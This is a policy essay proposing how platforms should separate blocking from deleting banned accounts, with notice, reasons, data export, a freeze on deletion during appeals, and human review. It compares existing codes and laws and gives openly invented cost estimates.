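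That project could make narrow tokens much more common, but permissions alone do not restore data that an agent was allowed to delete. NIST acknowledges that standards may not yet exist for balancing security against ease of use in human approval. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also concentrated on prevention, urging organisations in August to use sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). For now, each provider chooses its own recovery period.

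## What should a platform have to do before it closes an account for good?

A platform that bans a user still holds everything in the account, unlike an AI agent that has wiped a disk. The platform can correct a mistake until it deletes the contents. A fair procedure should therefore treat blocking the user and deleting the contents as separate decisions, each with its own conditions.

### Why deletion can wait

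Blocking an account provides nearly all the protection that deleting it would. Once a fraudster cannot sign in and others cannot see his posts, erasing ten years of his email does not make anyone safer.

Platforms have reasons to delete closed accounts eventually. Storage costs money, thieves could steal the data, and companies in the EU can't keep personal data for longer than they need it. None of these requires deletion while the owner is still disputing the ban. Even with malware and illegal images, a platform only has to block public access immediately, and investigators may need the originals.

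### Three existing models

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary code that human rights groups and academics launched in 2018 and later expanded. Under the principles, a company that suspends an account should identify the content at issue, cite the exact clause the content broke and explain how the company found it. The user should still be able to read this notice after the account has closed. Someone who took no part in the original decision should review any appeal, along with any new information from the user. Twelve large companies, including Facebook and Google, had endorsed the principles by the time of the expanded version. That version was not designed as a template for regulation.

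The Oversight Board also said, in the principles it published with its 2026 ruling, that platforms should publish how many strikes lead to each penalty and have several levels of penalty before a permanent ban. It said users should be able to download their record of violations, follow the progress of an appeal and learn whether a government asked for the ban.

The Board asks for less human review than the Santa Clara code does. It wants platforms to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially after an immediate ban, but leaves each platform to decide which cases qualify. If software makes a mistake with high confidence, the case may not look doubtful to anyone until the user explains it.

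Many people told the Board that they could not download their content after a ban. Yet neither set of principles requires a platform to keep or return the contents of a closed account.

In the United Kingdom, a provider of bank or payment accounts must normally give 90 days' notice before it ends an open-ended contract. This rule comes from HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), in force since 28 April 2026. The provider must also explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and tell the customer how to complain to the provider and about any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) argues that the previous notice period of two months gave people and businesses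 too little time to find another provider.

The rule covers banks, electronic money firms and other payment providers, but not contracts that are also consumer credit agreements, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *New termination provisions for PSR contracts*. It applies only to contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. Older contracts keep the two-month period unless the firm chooses to apply the new terms, so long-standing customers may have less protection than new ones. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises these firms, updated its guidance to match on 7 May, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA updates guidance on its role under the Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2026) reports.

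| | Santa Clara Principles | Oversight Board | UK payment accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | No | Yes, for newer contracts |
| Reasons | The content, the clause and how the company found it | The rule, the penalty and the part automation played | Enough detail to understand the closure |
| Steps before closure | No fixed period | Several levels of penalty, except for the worst violations | 90 days' notice |
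| Human review | On appeal | Priority in edge cases | Not specified |
| Contents | Not covered | Not covered | Time to move the money out |

Under an exception to the British rule, a provider need not give any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime, including fraud. The Treasury first proposed a stricter test of reasonable belief, but relaxed it after the industry objected. A provider can also skip the notice if it cannot complete the identity checks that money laundering law requires. If a software fraud flag counts as reasonable grounds, a customer flagged by mistake may get neither a warning nor an explanation.

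The British 90-day notice period would work well on social media if the platform blocked the user first and then gave notice before deleting the account's contents, because it could hardly let a suspected abuser carry on for 90 days. A bank customer uses the period to move money elsewhere, and a banned user could use it to download photos and tell customers where to find the business.

### Narrower blocks and smaller penalties

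By default, a platform should block a user only from the service where the problem arose, and it should have to give a reason for going further. Someone who posts spam under videos, for example, could lose the ability to comment but keep their email. Google already reserves the right to block a user from one service or from all of them, and it has promised the narrower penalty for its coding tool Antigravity.

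A stolen password, or an abuser who would carry on in another app, can justify a wider block. Even then, the platform can often let the owner read incoming messages, which matters because other companies send login codes and bills to the account's address.

Penalties should also increase in steps. Facebook suspends accounts for longer periods as violations accumulate, and Meta's strikes expire after a year. The Oversight Board suggests a read-only mode for Instagram, in which the user can sign in but cannot post. People usually defend such steps because they give a guilty user a chance to change, but they also let an innocent user expose a faulty detector when only a week of posting is at stake. If the platform tells the user that a picture of a chessboard caused the first strike, the user can contest it before a few more strikes close the account.

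Escalating penalties do not help someone banned over a single finding. For serious violations with mitigating circumstances, the Board suggests a long suspension with a fixed end, as Meta has imposed on public leaders during civil unrest. The suspended person keeps the account and still has a reason to follow the rules.

### Reasons, copies and a freeze on deletion

A useful notice identifies the rule and what broke it. The user needs to see the post if that was the reason, or at least the date and the other account's name if the reason was a login or a linked account. EU law requires platforms to give reasons for bans over users' content, but American law makes such a requirement harder to impose. A 2021 Florida law would have made large platforms explain each moderation decision, but a federal appeals court held that this was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court later set that ruling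 aside, so the question is still open.

The same law gives banned users an unusually clear right to retrieve their data. According to the text published by the Florida Senate, a platform must let them retrieve all of their content and data for at least 60 days after notice of the ban. The right covers permanent bans and bans of 14 days or more, and it applies to platforms with annual revenue above $100 million or at least 100 million monthly users. The state can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

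EFF's *11th Circuit's Ruling to Uphold Injunction Against Florida's Social Media Law* (2022) reports that the appeals court let this retrieval right stand. The industry is still fighting much of the rest of the law. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (18 June 2026) sends the case to trial, but does not list the retrieval right among the challenged provisions. Platforms may find this right easier to accept because it leaves them free to ban whomever they choose. That makes it a promising model for other American states, even though the judge found that the law as a whole was designed to curb platforms' supposed liberal bias.

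A 60-day wait before deletion is too short if the appeal lasts longer. An appeal should automatically pause deletion until the platform and any outside body have finished with the case. The user should then get a final period to download everything. Suppose a platform gives users six months to appeal and bans someone on 1 March. The user appeals on 20 August and loses on 1 October. If the user then gets 60 days to download the contents, the platform could delete them on 30 November at the earliest. The user could ask for earlier deletion.

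Before that deletion, a person who can reopen the account should check that the evidence supports the ban, that the notice reached the real owner and that no appeal is still open. In *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, York and McSherry (2020) called for limits on automation early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A human check before deletion is a more modest demand, since software could still impose the block.

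| Requirement | Where it is already law | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Block only the service concerned | No specific rule in the laws discussed here; Google promises it for one tool | A general duty |
| Graduated penalties | EU, a warning before suspension for frequent, clearly illegal posts | Steps for other violations |
| Rule and evidence | EU platforms; newer UK payment accounts, with exceptions | Most American accounts |
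| Export of data | Florida, for 60 days; EU, on request | An automatic offer elsewhere |
| Preservation during an appeal | EU, on request and for a legal claim | An automatic freeze |
| Human review before deletion | EU platform workers, whose block itself needs a human decision | A check before any ordinary account's contents go |

### Child abuse material

A platform cannot return illegal images, and it should immediately block the account and hide the images. But it does not have to destroy the rest of the account. American law requires a platform that reports child abuse material to preserve even the reported material for a year. The platform could keep the disputed files under tight restrictions and let the user download the others after a check.

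A platform may have good reason to delay that download until a reviewer or investigator has looked at the files, and in some cases to refuse it. If the user is a real abuser, harmless-looking photos may show a victim, and police may need the account untouched. These are also reasons to preserve the account, and an innocent parent may need the same files as evidence.

Users who appeal such a ban at Google agree to let the company examine the account's data. This can help if the data contains the explanation, such as a message from a clinic. Users must also be able to send evidence from outside the account. Mark, the San Francisco father, had a police finding in his favour, and under a fair procedure the reviewer would have had to consider it.

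### Hijacked accounts

An automatic right to export could harm the victim of a hijacking, because a thief who still controls the login could download the victim's entire archive. The platform should preserve the data but delay the download until the owner passes an identity check. It should send the notice to an address or phone number that was on the account before the suspected break-in, because the thief may have changed the contact details.

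The reviewer should then ask who posted the material as well as whether it broke a rule. Signs of a break-in shortly before the post should count as a strong reason to restore the account.

### Mass spam

Spammers create accounts in bulk, so a detailed notice for each would waste effort. The Santa Clara Principles allow exceptions to notice for spam, phishing and malware if companies publish them. For suspected spam accounts, a simple message and a code sent to a phone would be enough at first, provided a reviewer looks at the case of anyone who enters the code and still objects.

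A platform could wrongly apply the exception to a real person because its software has classified them as a bot, as Google did with the developer Noah. The exception should depend on facts that someone can check, such as whether the account is a day old, is empty and belongs to a group of a thousand created in the same minute. A ten-year-old account full of letters should get the full procedure however the software has classified it. The British exception for suspected crime has the same weakness, because the suspicion itself removes the customer's protection.

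### Fraudsters who learn from the evidence

Explaining a closure could help criminals avoid detection, and American banks are also legally barred from revealing that they have sent the authorities a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other agencies on 2 September, explains what banks may still disclose. A bank can tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, and it can discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions. It may do so even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report exists.

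Platforms could similarly tell customers what happened in the account without revealing how the detector works. A notice such as "We closed your account because of a $900 payment to this person on 3 March" gives an innocent customer something specific to answer. If the customer did not make the payment, the notice also warns them of a theft. The platform can still keep secret that its software flags three payments within an hour from a new device.

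This would not remove the risk entirely. Someone who runs 50 accounts could compare the notices and work out which payments the software missed. In such cases the platform could give the user a summary and show the full evidence to an independent reviewer. But a customer with one account cannot make that comparison, so the risk is a poor reason to refuse every user an explanation.

The FinCEN statement permits banks to explain account closures but creates no new duty to do so. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) argues that regulators should make explanations mandatory.

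### What would the reviewers cost?

The number of reviewers depends on how many accounts the platform closes, how many owners appeal and how long each case takes:

reviewers = bans per year × appeal rate × minutes per case ÷ 60 ÷ hours one reviewer works per year

The figures below are invented. They assume 1 million permanent bans a year and 1,750 working hours per reviewer.

| Invented case | Share of bans reviewed | Minutes per case | Reviewers needed |
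|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Few, simple appeals | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Middle case | 20% | 15 | 29 |
| Many, difficult appeals | 40% | 30 | 115 |
| Every ban, appealed or not | 100% | 15 | 143 |

If a reviewer costs $70,000 a year, review in the middle case costs about $2 million. At two cents per gigabyte per month, preserving 10 gigabytes for six months costs $1.20 per account, or $1.2 million for all the accounts. Review and preservation together cost a little over $3 per closed account. Managers, translators, secure storage and support for staff who look at disturbing images would add to the cost, but a large platform could probably afford several times as much.

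A platform needs far fewer reviewers if spam accounts go through the shorter procedure. Suppose it closes 50 million accounts a year, and 49 million of them are new, empty fakes. Spending 15 minutes on every account would take 7,143 reviewers, while spending 15 minutes on each of the million that aren't fakes would take 143. If 1% of the fakes pass the phone check and appeal, and each appeal takes two minutes, the platform needs ten more reviewers.

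HM Treasury expects the British government's own rule to cost payment providers £76.1 million over ten years, or about £7.6 million a year for the whole industry. This covers learning the rules and changing procedures and systems, so it supports the view that notice and reasons are affordable, but it doesn't include human review. The government also declined to exempt small providers, because an exemption would have left their customers unsure of their rights. A small platform closes fewer accounts and needs fewer reviewers, though it would still have to build the download and the freeze.

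### Should some accounts get more protection?

The spam example already has different rules for different accounts, and a platform could add more tiers. An account's age, the purchases it holds or the income it brings in could each justify a faster appeal, or a review before deletion even if the owner never responds. The Santa Clara Principles suggest that companies consider faster appeals for urgent material, such as political posts during an election.

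Tiers may favour prominent users, who already get help through journalists and contacts. A platform that designs its own tiers has a commercial reason to put its most profitable users first. Meta has faced this complaint over cross-check, a programme that gave extra review to posts by celebrities, politicians and business partners.

But a tier can also protect people with less power. The British notice rule lets providers and larger businesses agree to drop its protections, while consumers, very small businesses and charities keep them. A platform's tiers could also protect weaker users if they depended on what the owner stands to lose rather than on followers, fame or advertising spending. A family's account with 13 years of photos would then rank above a celebrity's month-old spare account. Users with a paid support plan should not get a better hearing either, because the platform would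 then profit from users' fear of its mistakes.

Each criterion has faults. Spammers buy old accounts because age makes them look genuine. A teenager or a refugee may have a new account that holds their only contact with relatives. Income is hard to prove from outside a locked account, and asking for tax records would exclude people who sell a few things informally. The tiers should therefore affect only how quickly a person reviews the case and whether that review happens without an appeal. Every real user should get the reasons, the download where it is safe, the freeze on deletion and a human review on request. Anyone in the spam tier should be able to leave it by showing that they are a real person.
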